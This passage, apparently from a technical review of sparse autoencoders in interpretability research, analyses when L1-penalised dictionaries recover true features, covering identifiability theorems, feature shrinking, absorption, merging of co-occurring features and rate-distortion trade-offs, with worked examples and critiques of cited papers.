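In the first example, one feature has its own neuron and the other two point in opposite directions along a second neuron. With strengths (0.5, 1, 0.8), the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature drops from 1 to 0.2, which Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking. It was the strongest feature but now looks weaker than the first, which could mislead someone who interprets an input by its most active unit. The drop comes from interference between the second and third features, since there is no penalty that could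 cause it.

The second example uses three vectors at 120° with strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses two of the three features.

These examples overstate the encoder's share of the error, because the features partly cancel in y before the encoder receives it. In the first example, the non-negative code with the smallest L1 norm is also (0.5, 0.2, 0), so an L1 solver would do no better. In the second, that code is (0.4, 0.2, 0). Cancellation removes 0.3 from each feature, and only the remaining errors of 0.1 and 0.2 come from using a single-layer encoder.

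The theorem is incorrect as stated. Its proof shows that the reconstruction error averages to zero when W = Fᵀ, but a zero average error does not guarantee that the loss is at its minimum. For the three vectors at 120°, four hidden units with weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, so their loss is zero. With W = Fᵀ, the reconstruction of f₁ + f₂ has only half the correct length. An L1 penalty would favour units that match the features over these four when features appear alone, but the analysis does not include one.

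Even with three units, Fᵀ is not optimal if features appear together. Suppose half the inputs contain one feature and half contain two, all with strength 1. The average loss with W = Fᵀ is 0.125. Multiplying every weight by √1.2 ≈ 1.1 lowers it to 0.1, because this reduces the error on pairs by more than it increases the error on single features.

### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

A second theorem in the same paper is better supported. As S approaches 1, almost every input that contains any feature contains exactly one. If no two feature vectors have a positive dot product, the encoder Fᵀ recovers such inputs exactly. The loss from single-feature inputs is then zero, so Fᵀ is optimal in this limit.

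Both conditions are hard to meet. For 99% of the inputs with any active features to have only one, about 98% of all inputs must have none. But Cui and colleagues use autoencoders with 32 active units per input in their language-model experiments. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m non-zero vectors with no positive dot products between them, so the result covers at most twice as many features as dimensions, or 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions. Their analysis leaves out biases, which would help when dot products are slightly positive, as in the pentagon.

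Cui and colleagues also state that, with exactly n hidden units, Fᵀ is the only optimal solution in this limit, apart from the order of the units. Their proof covers only the case of two perpendicular features, and the claim fails for four features pointing right, up, left and down. No two of these have a positive dot product, but the cross of four units described earlier reconstructs them perfectly at any rotation, so without an L1 penalty every rotation is equally optimal.

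### A reweighted loss

A low reconstruction loss can hide a large error in the code. Let e be the true code minus the encoder's code. When W = Fᵀ, the reconstruction loss is ‖F e‖² and the squared error of the code is ‖e‖², so the two differ by

eᵀ(FᵀF − I)e

In the example of vanishing features, the reconstruction loss is 0.03 but the squared error of the code is 0.5. In the example of shrinking features, the reconstruction is perfect and the squared error of the code is 1.28.

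Cui and colleagues propose multiplying each neuron's reconstruction error by its own weight γ before squaring. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of these weights, the loss becomes ‖Γ(y − Wᵀ ReLU(W y))‖², and FᵀF in the formula above becomes FᵀΓ²F. They recommend weights near 1 for neurons that carry a single feature and smaller weights for more polysemantic neurons, to reduce the effect of interference. Because F is unknown in practice, they base the weights on each neuron's variance, which they treat as a rough measure of how monosemantic the neuron is.

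Reweighting can't recover information that is missing from y. In the example of shrinking features, F e = 0, so ΓF e = 0 for any weights. More generally, an autoencoder that reconstructs every input perfectly has zero loss with or without the weights. Reweighting can help only when some reconstruction error remains, by changing which errors training reduces first.

Reweighting helped in their experiments. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted autoencoder recovered the true codes more accurately than the standard one when the features were not very sparse, and it reconstructed y about as well. They also trained TopK autoencoders on all 12 layers of the language model Pythia-160M. They scored each unit by having one language model describe the inputs that activated it most and another use that description to predict whether other inputs would activate it. With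 weights proportional to the variance, the average score rose by 3.8 percentage points, with gains in every layer. This is evidence that the units became easier to describe. Nobody knows whether they also came closer to the features that Pythia uses, because there is no list of those features to compare them with.

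## Whether reconstruction and sparsity determine the feature vectors

An encoder is useful only if its dictionary is correct. The autoencoder has to learn that dictionary from the activation vectors alone, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct them.

### A dictionary that copies the neurons

An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly without separating any features. For a layer with m neurons and activation vector y, 2m hidden units are enough. For each neuron i, one unit computes ReLU(yᵢ) and another computes ReLU(−yᵢ), and their decoder columns point in the positive and negative directions along that neuron's axis. Since yᵢ = ReLU(yᵢ) − ReLU(−yᵢ), the output equals y for every possible input, so the reconstruction loss is zero. Yet each pair of units is exactly as polysemantic as the neuron it copies. For a layer of 512 neurons, this takes 1,024 units, fewer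 than many sparse autoencoders have.

More generally, for any invertible n × n matrix M, the dictionary FM with the codes M⁻¹x gives the same activation vectors as F with the codes x. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore distinguish between identifying the code when the dictionary is known, which compressed sensing guarantees, and identifying the dictionary itself. Most choices of M turn sparse codes into dense ones, so a preference for sparse codes might single out F.

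The L1 penalty expresses such a preference. For the three vectors at 120°, with every active feature at strength 1, the L1 costs are:

| Active features | Copying the neurons | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1.366 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1.366 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 1.366 | 2 |
| f₁ and f₃ | 1.366 | 2 |
| f₂ and f₃ | 1 | 2 |

If features appear alone and equally often, the average L1 penalty is 1.244 for copying and 1 for the true dictionary, the minimum allowed by the triangle inequality. Copying has the lower penalty for pairs because the two vectors partly cancel in y. If all pairs are equally common too, copying has the lower average penalty once more than 24% of the samples contain a pair.

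Copying is much less likely to have a lower L1 penalty than the true dictionary in large layers. A unit vector in a random direction in 512 dimensions has an L1 norm of about 18. If k random features are active at strength 1, y has a length of about √k, so the penalty is about 18√k for copying and k for the true dictionary. Copying has the lower penalty only when more than about 330 features are active. The L1 penalty is therefore enough to rule out copying in practice, but ruling out all other alternatives to the true dictionary requires a theorem.

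### When sparse codes determine the dictionary

Sparse data can determine the dictionary even in superposition, except for the order of the features, which no method can recover, and their scale, which is a matter of convention. Hillar and Sommer proved this for k-sparse codes in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Any 2k columns of F must be linearly independent, which is the same condition that makes the codes unique when F is known, and the data must contain enough samples of every combination of k features. Any dictionary with n columns that reproduces all the samples with k-sparse codes then equals F up to order and scale.

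For k = 1, the proof is short and needs only one sample of each feature. In the rival dictionary, each sample must be a multiple of a single column. Two features can't be multiples of the same column, because they would then be parallel, so each of the n columns matches one of the n features. For k = 2, the samples containing f₁ and f₂ fill a plane, and those containing f₁ and f₃ fill another. These planes meet only along the line of f₁. Pairs of the rival dictionary's columns must span both planes, and the lines where such planes meet determine those columns.

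In the running example, the condition holds only for k = 1. If two features may be active at once, we can rotate the whole triangle of arrows by any angle and still reach every point in the plane with two non-negative activations. Reconstruction and a limit of two active units therefore do not determine the directions.

The theorem also needs a lot of data. If the feature strengths are random, k + 1 samples of each combination of k active features are enough. For 1,000 features with three active at a time, the total is about 665 million samples. For a million features with 100 active at a time, it is more than 10⁴⁴².

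Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, needed far fewer samples because they assumed that each feature is active independently with probability θ and that its strength is as likely to be negative as positive. They also assumed that F is square and invertible, which excludes superposition.

Spielman and colleagues consider the values of one feature across all samples. Because F is invertible, some linear readout of y equals x₁ exactly, and it is non-zero in a fraction θ of the samples. A readout that mixes two features is non-zero whenever either is active, which happens almost twice as often when θ is small. The sparsest readouts are therefore the individual features. Spielman and colleagues find them by minimising the L1 norm of a readout across the samples, which linear programming can do efficiently.

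This doesn't apply to superposition, where no linear readout isolates a feature. In the running example, the sparsest readouts, such as (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃), each mix two features.

The classical result closest to a sparse autoencoder is by Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*. They consider every dictionary with unit-length columns that reproduces the data exactly, and ask whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of the codes' total L1 norm, so that any small change to it raises the norm.

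Whether reconstruction and sparsity determine the feature vectors depends on the signs of the features' strengths and how often the features occur together, as an example with two perpendicular features shows. If the first column tilts towards f₂ by a small angle ε, the second entry of each code must change from x₂ to about x₂ − εx₁ to keep reproducing the data. This adds ε|x₁| to the L1 penalty in samples that contain only feature 1. In samples that contain both features, it adds that amount if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and subtracts it if they have the same sign. If positive and negative strengths are equally common, the changes in samples with both features nearly cancel, so the tilt raises the total penalty. If all strengths are positive, the penalty falls in every sample that contains both features. For features of equal strength, the tilt then lowers the total penalty when feature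 1 appears more often with feature 2 than without it. ReLU prevents this particular tilt because the tilt requires negative activations, but the same reduction in penalty causes features that occur together to merge.

Gribonval and Schnass proved their theorem only for square dictionaries with small enough dot products between columns. Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*, extended it to dictionaries with more columns than dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the five results are:

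| Result | Superposition allowed? | Active features per sample | Samples | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Yes | At most k, with any 2k columns independent | k + 1 for each combination | Only one dictionary fits |
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | No | Up to a fixed share of n | n log n | Only one dictionary fits |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | No | About √n | n² log² n | An efficient method finds it |
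| Gribonval and Schnass | No | A fixed share θ of n | n log n | Local minimum of L1 |
| Geng and colleagues | Yes | At most about 1/μ | n³k | Local minimum of L1 |

The sample sizes are sufficient for recovery but probably not necessary. In simulations, Geng and colleagues recovered dictionaries from only 5n log n samples when the codes were sparse enough, including in cases with more features than dimensions.

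A local minimum is also a weak guarantee, because it means only that training stays at the true dictionary if it gets close enough. There may be other minima, some with a lower loss. Gribonval and Schnass found no others in two-dimensional experiments when the data were sparse enough, and left the general case open. So for superposition, the classical theory provides a uniqueness theorem that requires an infeasible amount of data and an L1 theorem that applies only near the true dictionary.

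### When the number of features is unknown

The classical theorems compare dictionaries of the same, known size. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders don't know n, and usually provide more units than they expect to need. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* therefore uses a looser definition of identifiability. Another dictionary counts as equivalent if we can sort its columns into n groups so that a non-negative combination of the columns in each group points almost exactly along one feature. A feature can therefore be split among several columns.

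The paper proves that the data determine the features in this sense under four conditions:

- Each sample contains at most a fixed number of features, with non-negative strengths.
- When a feature is present, its average strength is not close to zero.
- Of the samples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is well below 1/√n.
- The feature vectors are nearly perpendicular.

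The theorem allows superposition and makes no assumption about the probability distribution of the codes. It relies mostly on the third condition, that any two features rarely occur together. Because of this, for each feature vector there is a weighted sum of the samples that isolates it while the others nearly average out. The rival dictionary and its codes must satisfy the conditions too, which excludes a dictionary that copies the neurons, because its codes aren't sparse.

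The third condition is the hardest to meet. The threshold 1/√n is 6.25% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million, and far more than 0.1% of Python files contain the word "import". In the paper's simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached the threshold. They didn't use an L1 penalty, so they don't establish that the same threshold applies to L1.

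### Controlling how often each unit fires

The same paper replaces the L1 penalty with a training rule called bias adaptation. Each hidden unit has a target firing frequency, such as 1% of inputs. Gradient descent trains the weights on the reconstruction loss alone, and a separate rule adjusts the biases every 50 steps. It lowers the bias of any unit that fires more often than its target, by a fraction of the largest value the unit has recently reached before ReLU. It raises the bias of any unit that almost never fires. The full version divides the units into groups, with the target halving from one group to the next, so that there are suitable units for both common and rare features.

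An L1 penalty also lowers the biases, but how often the units fire depends on λ and the data. Bias adaptation sets this frequency directly, and its second half can revive dead units, which the L1 penalty can't.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that, after a constant number of steps, a simplified version of this rule gives every feature a unit whose weights point almost exactly along the feature's vector. The proof assumes that the feature vectors are random, all biases are fixed at the same negative value, and each unit contributes so little to the output that the units learn independently. The target frequency must be higher than the feature's frequency f and lower than roughly √f. For a feature present in one input in 10,000, that means a target between 0.01% and 1%. The upper limit is lower when the layer has few dimensions for its number of features.

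The proof requires an unrealistic number of units. For n features, it needs roughly n(1/q)ˢ units if s features of equal strength are active in each sample and the target frequency is q. With 384 features, three active features and a target of 1%, this gives 384 million units, whereas the paper's simulations used at most three units per feature. The proof needs so many because its units don't affect one another, so several can learn the same feature. In ordinary training, once a unit reconstructs a feature, that feature disappears from the remaining error, and other units are less likely to learn it.

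There is a proof that a method closely related to the L1 autoencoder can find features in superposition from a random start. The proof doesn't cover the L1 penalty itself, and its conditions on co-occurrence are strict. The paper also reports tests of the full rule on language models.

### Zero loss without the true features

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even when the features are sparse directions, training has many solutions with almost no loss, and that some of these solutions contain none of the features.

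Their analysis assumes that features are so rare that practically no input contains two. The loss is then a weighted sum, over the features, of

‖fᵢ − D ReLU(W fᵢ)‖²

This loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder reconstructs each feature vector on its own. With more units than features, many choices of W and D achieve this. Tang and colleagues show an example with four features in which training brings the loss close to zero, but no learned direction matches any feature. Copying the neurons is another solution.

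But this loss has no L1 term. With a moderate L1 penalty and features that appear alone, the triangle-inequality argument applies. Copying the neurons and similar solutions still reconstruct everything, but they are no longer optimal, provided that the encoder can produce the codes that go with the true dictionary. The result is a strong argument against judging an autoencoder by its reconstruction loss, but it is little evidence about where the L1-penalised loss has its global minimum.

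The approximation also requires features to be rarer than Tang and colleagues assume. They apply it whenever each feature is active with a probability of at most 1/n. At 1/n, their bound on its error is n²C/n² = C, where C is the largest squared error the autoencoder can make, so the bound is uninformative. The approximation is good only when most inputs contain no features, but inputs in their own benchmark contain ten on average.

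### Two features stuck on one unit

Their second negative result concerns training that stops too early. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and two hidden units. The first unit has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½). The second unit is dead, meaning it never activates. Either feature gives the first unit an activation of 1, so the output is (½, ½) in both cases. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total.

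Changing only the decoder can't reduce this error, because (½, ½) is already the average of the two targets. Changing only the encoder can't either, because the remaining error for f₁, (½, −½), is perpendicular to the decoder column, so a larger or smaller activation doesn't help. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every assignment of features to units in which each feature activates exactly one unit and some unit responds to several, as long as an encoder can produce that assignment. If there are at least as many units as features, any such assignment leaves at least one unit dead.

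However, gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, so it need not get stuck at a partial minimum. In this example, we can gradually turn the first unit's column and encoder weights towards f₁. The error on f₁ falls exactly as fast as the error on f₂ rises, and the loss stays at 1 throughout.

An L1 penalty gives that ground a slope. Let the column have length one and make an angle θ with f₁. The best activations are cos θ − λ/2 and sin θ − λ/2, or zero where these are negative. While both are positive, the total loss is

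2 − (cos θ − λ/2)² − (sin θ − λ/2)²

For λ = 0.2, this loss is 1.26 at 45° and 1.19 when the column points along f₁. The shared position is now the highest point on the path, so any small imbalance turns the unit towards one feature. The L1 penalty makes the unit monosemantic, but the second unit is still dead and the other feature is lost. With both units working, the loss would be 0.38.

The penalty is less helpful when the features point in similar directions. If they are 60° apart, a column halfway between them reconstructs both fairly well. For λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.83 with the column halfway and 1.03 with it on either feature. The halfway position is a local minimum for every λ below about 1.15, and training can stay there even though two working units would again bring the loss to 0.38. If the cosine similarity is only 0.05, a λ of 0.14 is enough to move the unit away from the halfway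 position. Tang and colleagues' warning about local minima therefore applies to L1 autoencoders, mainly when features overlap.

Since these traps involve dead units, reviving the units should help. Tang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,072 units on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and gave dead units new weights after 5,000 steps. The final loss was lower than with standard training. This is consistent with their explanation, although extra working units would probably reduce the loss even if the explanation were wrong.

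### Anchoring some of the features

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a remedy. It requires some feature directions to be known in advance, and adds a penalty that pulls one encoder row and one decoder column towards each of them. Fixing some features is meant to leave less freedom for the rest.

They tested anchoring on a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 hidden units. A feature counted as recovered if some encoder row had a dot product above 0.95 with it, and the scores covered only features without anchors. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK autoencoders. For ReLU autoencoders, recovery was 0% with and without anchoring, and the average best dot product rose only from 0.205 to 0.246. The best of 16,000 random directions would have a dot product of about 0.15 with a feature, so the ReLU autoencoders had learned almost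 nothing about the features.

Tang and colleagues attribute L1's poor result to insufficient sparsity constraints, so it isn't evidence about a well-chosen penalty. Their TopK results support this explanation. With 128 active units, TopK recovered 86.7% of the features without anchoring, and with 32 it recovered all of them. Tightening the sparsity limit improved recovery more than anchoring, which supplies some of the true features.

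In another experiment, they report much larger gains for ReLU autoencoders, including 100% recovery of 800 features. But the average best dot product is only 0.436, which would be impossible if every feature exceeded the threshold, so those recovery rates are unreliable.

They also tested anchoring on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. CLIP's features aren't known, so they used the average vector of each ImageNet category instead. With 30 anchors, recovery by TopK autoencoders rose from 0% to 24%. However, the anchors and targets are both category averages, which may share a large component. If they do, a unit aligned with one average would also resemble many of the others.

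### Telling the failures apart

An L1 autoencoder can fail to recover the features because another dictionary has a lower loss, because training gets stuck, or because there is too little data. On synthetic data, we can distinguish these causes by comparing the trained autoencoder's full L1-penalised loss with that of the true dictionary, using the best code for each sample under the true dictionary.

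If the trained autoencoder has a lower loss than one that uses the true feature vectors, and this holds on new samples, the true vectors are not the global minimum. This happens with the 120° vectors when pairs of features are active together often enough that copying the neurons gives a lower loss. Recovering the true vectors then requires changing the penalty or the data, because better optimisation would only find the wrong vectors more reliably.

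If the trained autoencoder has the higher loss, it may be stuck in a local minimum, such as the one where a unit is shared and its neighbour is dead. New starting weights, reviving dead units or a wider hidden layer may then help. A limited encoder can also raise the loss. Recomputing the codes for the learned dictionary with an L1 solver can check for this before the higher loss is attributed to the dictionary.

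With too little data, the trained autoencoder has a lower loss on its training samples than one that uses the true feature vectors, but a higher loss on new samples. In the extreme case, there are as many units as samples and each sample becomes its own column, which gives the lowest possible L1 penalty but reveals no features. Gribonval and Schnass point out that avoiding this takes more samples than columns. Autoencoders trained on billions of activation vectors easily meet that condition, but a rare feature may still appear in only a few of those vectors. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their combination, and more samples of the same kind won't separate them.

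Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran part of this comparison. Their L1 solver worked well with the true dictionary, but it did not close the gap when given the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had learned, because the columns of those dictionaries pointed in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the columns, found better dictionaries when there were few features but also failed when there were many. These results show that the problem lies in the dictionary, but not whether the objective or the optimisation causes it.

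The true dictionary of a trained language model is unknown, and indirect scores are a poor substitute for comparing against it. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

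## Why features that occur together get merged

The L1 penalty favours short descriptions of the data, and the shortest description may not consist of the features that produced the data. When two perpendicular features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), are both active with strength 1, a single unit whose column m = (1, 1)/√2 points along their sum lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to √2. The reduction grows with the number of features, and with nine perpendicular features the penalty falls from 9 to 3.

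For features that occur alone, one unit per feature gives the lowest loss. The arrangement with the lowest overall loss therefore depends on how often the features occur together and how many units there are.

### Two hidden units

Suppose there are two features and two hidden units, whose activations may be negative. Each feature occurs alone in a fraction p of the samples, and both occur together in a fraction q. If each feature has its own unit, the average L1 penalty is 2p + 2q.

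The merged arrangement has the columns m and m′ = (1, −1)/√2. The pair now costs √2, but a lone feature needs both units: f₁ = (m + m′)/√2 and f₂ = (m − m′)/√2, which also cost √2 each. The average is 2√2p + √2q. Merging is cheaper when

(2 − √2)q > 2(√2 − 1)p

and since 2 − √2 = √2(√2 − 1), this simplifies to q > √2p. If each feature occurs alone in 10% of samples and the pair in another 10%, separate units cost 0.4 and merged ones 0.424. If the pair occurs in 20%, the costs are 0.6 and 0.566. This is the same boundary as the 41% given earlier for the linear layer.

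The √2 threshold comes from comparing only perpendicular pairs of columns. If the columns can lean towards each other, the true arrangement no longer has the lowest L1 penalty once q exceeds p. The improvement is small at first: at q = √2p, the best symmetric lean is about 3° and lowers the penalty by 0.5%.

ReLU changes this, because columns that lean inwards need a negative activation to reconstruct a lone feature exactly, and ReLU doesn't allow one. Shrinkage still has a weaker effect. When both features are active, each activation is too small by λ/2, which leaves an error of (λ/2, λ/2). Training reduces this error by pulling each column slightly towards the other feature, until the added error on lone features balances the pull. The columns are then off by about λq/2p radians, when that angle is small. With λ = 0.2 and a pair a tenth as common as each feature alone (q/p = 0.1), this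 is about 0.6°. Two ReLU units therefore stay close to the true features unless the features often occur together.

### A third hidden unit

With a spare unit, merging no longer makes lone features more expensive. Let the columns be f₁, f₂ and m, and let the encoder compute

z₁ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂)

z₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁)

z₃ = √2 · ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1)

If each feature is either absent or active with strength 1, the codes are:

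| Active features | y | Code | L1 cost | Cost on separate units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0, √2) | 1.41 | 2 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row, and the average L1 penalty is 2p + √2q, which is lower than 2p + 2q however rarely the features occur together. There is no longer a threshold, so independent features are merged too.

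The encoder relies on the features being either on or off. If f₁ occurs alone with strength 2, the first unit gives 2 and the third wrongly gives √2, so the output is (3, 1) instead of (2, 0). To be right at every strength, z₃ would have to be √2 times the smaller of y₁ and y₂, which no single ReLU unit can compute. Separate units can compute ReLU(y₁) and ReLU(y₂), which are exact at all strengths. So the limits of a single-layer encoder, which cause problems elsewhere, give the true features some protection against being merged here.

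Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the optimal L1-penalised dictionary without an encoder, when codes are non-negative and columns have length one. Whenever a sample activates two different columns, a new column pointing at that sample would reconstruct it with a smaller L1 penalty. With enough units, some optimal dictionary has one unit for every direction, or ray, in which data lie. Two on-off features produce three rays, and ten independent ones produce 1,023.

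Dorrell also shows that an extra unit stops helping only when every leftover error has length at most λ/2, in the notation used here. When two perpendicular features on separate units occur together, their leftover error is (λ/2, λ/2), which has length 0.71λ, so an extra unit would still help.

### Till's argument and the replies

Till described the problem in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (February 2024), using an example with three features and three units. Features 1 and 2 are much more common than feature 3, so the autoencoder may use its third unit for the combination of features 1 and 2 and leave out feature 3.

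Till gave no formula, but one can be derived if the features are perpendicular and either on or off, feature 3 always occurs alone, and the encoder can produce the best codes. Each time the pair occurs, the combination unit lowers the loss by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4. Each time feature 3 occurs, having no unit for it raises the loss by (1 − λ/2)². For λ = 0.2, giving feature 3's unit to the combination lowers the overall loss once the pair is about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. For λ = 1, it lowers the overall loss even if the pair is somewhat rarer than feature 3.

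Till argued that adding units may not help, because features 1 and 2 may occur in many proportions. Each proportion is a new direction, so the extra units may represent more combinations of the two before any represents feature 3. Combination units are also hard to spot because their descriptions can be sensible. If the network represents "the token is 'the'" and "this is mathematical prose" separately, a unit that combines them can still be described as "'the' in mathematical prose". Till suspected that many of the increasingly specific units in Bricken and colleagues' wider dictionaries were such combinations.

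A commenter asked which encoder biases would achieve the saving, since a unit pointing along the sum also responds to each feature alone. Another commenter answered with the construction above: one unit for the first feature without the second, one for the reverse, and one for both. A third posted a small example in which the trained autoencoder had learned none of the individual features, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* followed a few weeks later. One commenter argued that splitting features into pieces that are too small is still better than leaving them mixed, because researchers can trace computations through the pieces.

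### When one feature implies another

Many features come in pairs where the specific one never occurs without the general one, as with "labrador" and "dog". Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, with the two still perpendicular. The samples then contain either f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂.

Because f₂ never occurs alone here, merging doesn't need a spare unit. The unit for f₂ can switch to the column m without losing anything. The general unit then represents f₁ alone with an L1 penalty of 1, and the other unit represents f₁ + f₂ with a penalty of √2. By the triangle inequality, no code with unit-length columns can represent either kind of sample with a smaller penalty.

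The result is a "dog" unit that does not activate for labradors. This is called feature absorption, because the specific unit has absorbed part of the general feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a unit for female names that stops activating for "Lily" once another unit specialises in that name. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the example of a unit for numerical quantities that does not activate for dates and percentages.

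Gradient descent can get there gradually. Let δ measure how far absorption has gone, and let the specific unit's column point along f₂ + δf₁. The encoder

z₁ = ReLU(y₁ − δy₂)

z₂ = √(1 + δ²) · ReLU(y₂)

reconstructs both kinds of sample perfectly for every δ from 0 to 1. The cost of f₁ alone stays at 1, and the cost of the pair is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). That is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, and it falls all the way. No barrier separates the true features from full absorption, and neither λ nor the frequency of the specific feature matters, provided that both are above zero.

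This encoder needs no bias, so it handles varying feature strengths better than the three-unit encoder. It remains exact as long as the general feature is at least δ times as strong as the specific one. If the strengths vary, the general unit may keep firing weakly instead of outputting zero.

The argument doesn't require perpendicular features either. Suppose the two columns have cosine similarity c. Adding a small amount ε of the general column to the specific one lets z₁ fall by εz₂. This also lengthens the specific column by a factor of about 1 + εc, and rescaling it to unit length raises z₂ by εcz₂. The net change in the L1 cost is −ε(1 − c)z₂, which is negative unless the columns coincide. This is a simple case of one of Dorrell's results, that a general unit and a specific unit that fires only alongside it can't both be in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them.

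Absorption removes the instability because the two units are no longer active together. Feature splitting also removes it, by replacing the general unit with a separate unit for each kind of dog. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general unit becomes the unit for "any dog not covered by the others".

### Sparsity, reconstruction error and polysemanticity

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello turn the conflict into a theory with three quantities:

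- The rate R is the average number of active hidden units.
- The distortion D is the average squared reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity P is the average over units of 1 − c², where c is the unit's largest cosine similarity (in absolute value) with any true feature. A unit along a single feature scores 0, and one along f₁ + f₂ scores 0.5.

Their most general theorem states that a stricter limit on P can't reduce the lowest achievable R at a given D, or the lowest achievable D at a given R. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from, so the best of them can't be better than before. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, but it leaves open the possibility that requiring monosemanticity doesn't raise either minimum.

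To measure the cost, they prove an identity for monosemantic autoencoders:

D + R = the average number of active features

The reason is simple bookkeeping. Each active feature either switches on its unit, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the output, which adds 1 to the squared error. A monosemantic autoencoder can only trade one for the other. A polysemantic one can do better than both, as the two perpendicular features show when each occurs alone in 10% of samples and both occur in another 10%:

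| Hidden units | R | D | D + R | P | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| f₁ only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| f₁, f₂ and m | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.341 |

A monosemantic autoencoder can match the perfect reconstruction in the last row only if its rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Mencattini and colleagues call this kind of increase a rate tax.

They also work out when a joint unit reduces the average squared error if there are three features and only two units. Suppose the units represent features 2 and 3, and we replace the unit for feature 2 with a joint unit that is active only when features 1 and 2 are both present. The squared error falls by 1 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together, and rises by 1 whenever feature 2 occurs without feature 1. The replacement therefore reduces the average error if feature 2 occurs with feature 1 more often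 than without it.

This condition is the basis for their claim that merging depends on joint occurrence and not on correlation. Two independent features that are each present in 60% of samples meet it, even though their correlation is zero. But independent features can meet it only if feature 1 is present in more than half of all samples, in which case it isn't sparse. For two rare features, the condition implies a strong positive correlation. So when units are scarce and features are sparse, correlation is still a useful warning sign of merging. When units are plentiful, by contrast, even features that occur together by chance are worth merging.

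The identity and these inequalities assume that the features are perpendicular (so there is no superposition), every active feature has strength 1, the biases are zero, and encoder and decoder directions are plain sums of features. These are strong assumptions, and the last two don't fit the joint unit very well, because a ReLU unit without a bias that is off for each of two features alone is also off for their sum. The inequalities therefore compare ideal codes, some of which the assumed encoder can't compute.

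The toy experiments are less restrictive. In one, a TopK autoencoder had three units, two of them active at a time, for four features that were each present 20% of the time. It started out nearly monosemantic, but its columns turned towards mixtures of features during training as the reconstruction error fell. In the larger experiment, Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 20 features in six dimensions, with about 0.6 features active per sample. They varied the number of active units from 1 to 8 and the strength of an added penalty on polysemanticity. Tighter limits on any one of the three quantities made the other two worse. These runs suggest that the trade-off also holds under superposition, though they don't test the identity, because twenty vectors in six dimensions can't all be perpendicular.

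### Counting units instead of adding up activations

The theory counts active units, whereas L1 adds up their activations, but much of the theory still applies to L1. The general theorem holds because its proof works for any penalty. The identity also holds if we ignore shrinkage, because each unit in a monosemantic autoencoder then has an activation of 1 when its feature is present, so the activations add up to the number of active units.

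Replacing two active units with one halves the number of active units, but lowers the L1 cost by only 29% if the two features are perpendicular. The L1 saving depends on the angle between the features. If two unit-length features have cosine similarity c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c), so merging them lowers the cost from 2 to 1.73 for c = 0.5 and to 1 for c = −0.5. L1 therefore gives the strongest incentive to merge features that partly cancel, whereas the count falls by the same amount at any angle.

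The difference is larger still in Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, who use "absorption" for something else: one unit for a general category that replaces the units for its members. In their model, each member's vector is v + αr, where v is a direction common to the category and r is a perpendicular direction of the member's own. When k members are present, k units reconstruct them exactly. A single unit along v leaves a squared error of α²k but saves k − 1 active units. With a charge of λ per active unit, the single unit is therefore cheaper when

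λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two members present and 0.31 with five. Trained TopK autoencoders switched to the category unit at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. The threshold formula does not apply to L1. The separate units each have an activation of √(1 + α²), so for α = 0.5 their L1 penalty is only 12% higher than the category unit's, however many members are present.

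### Does training reach the merged dictionary?

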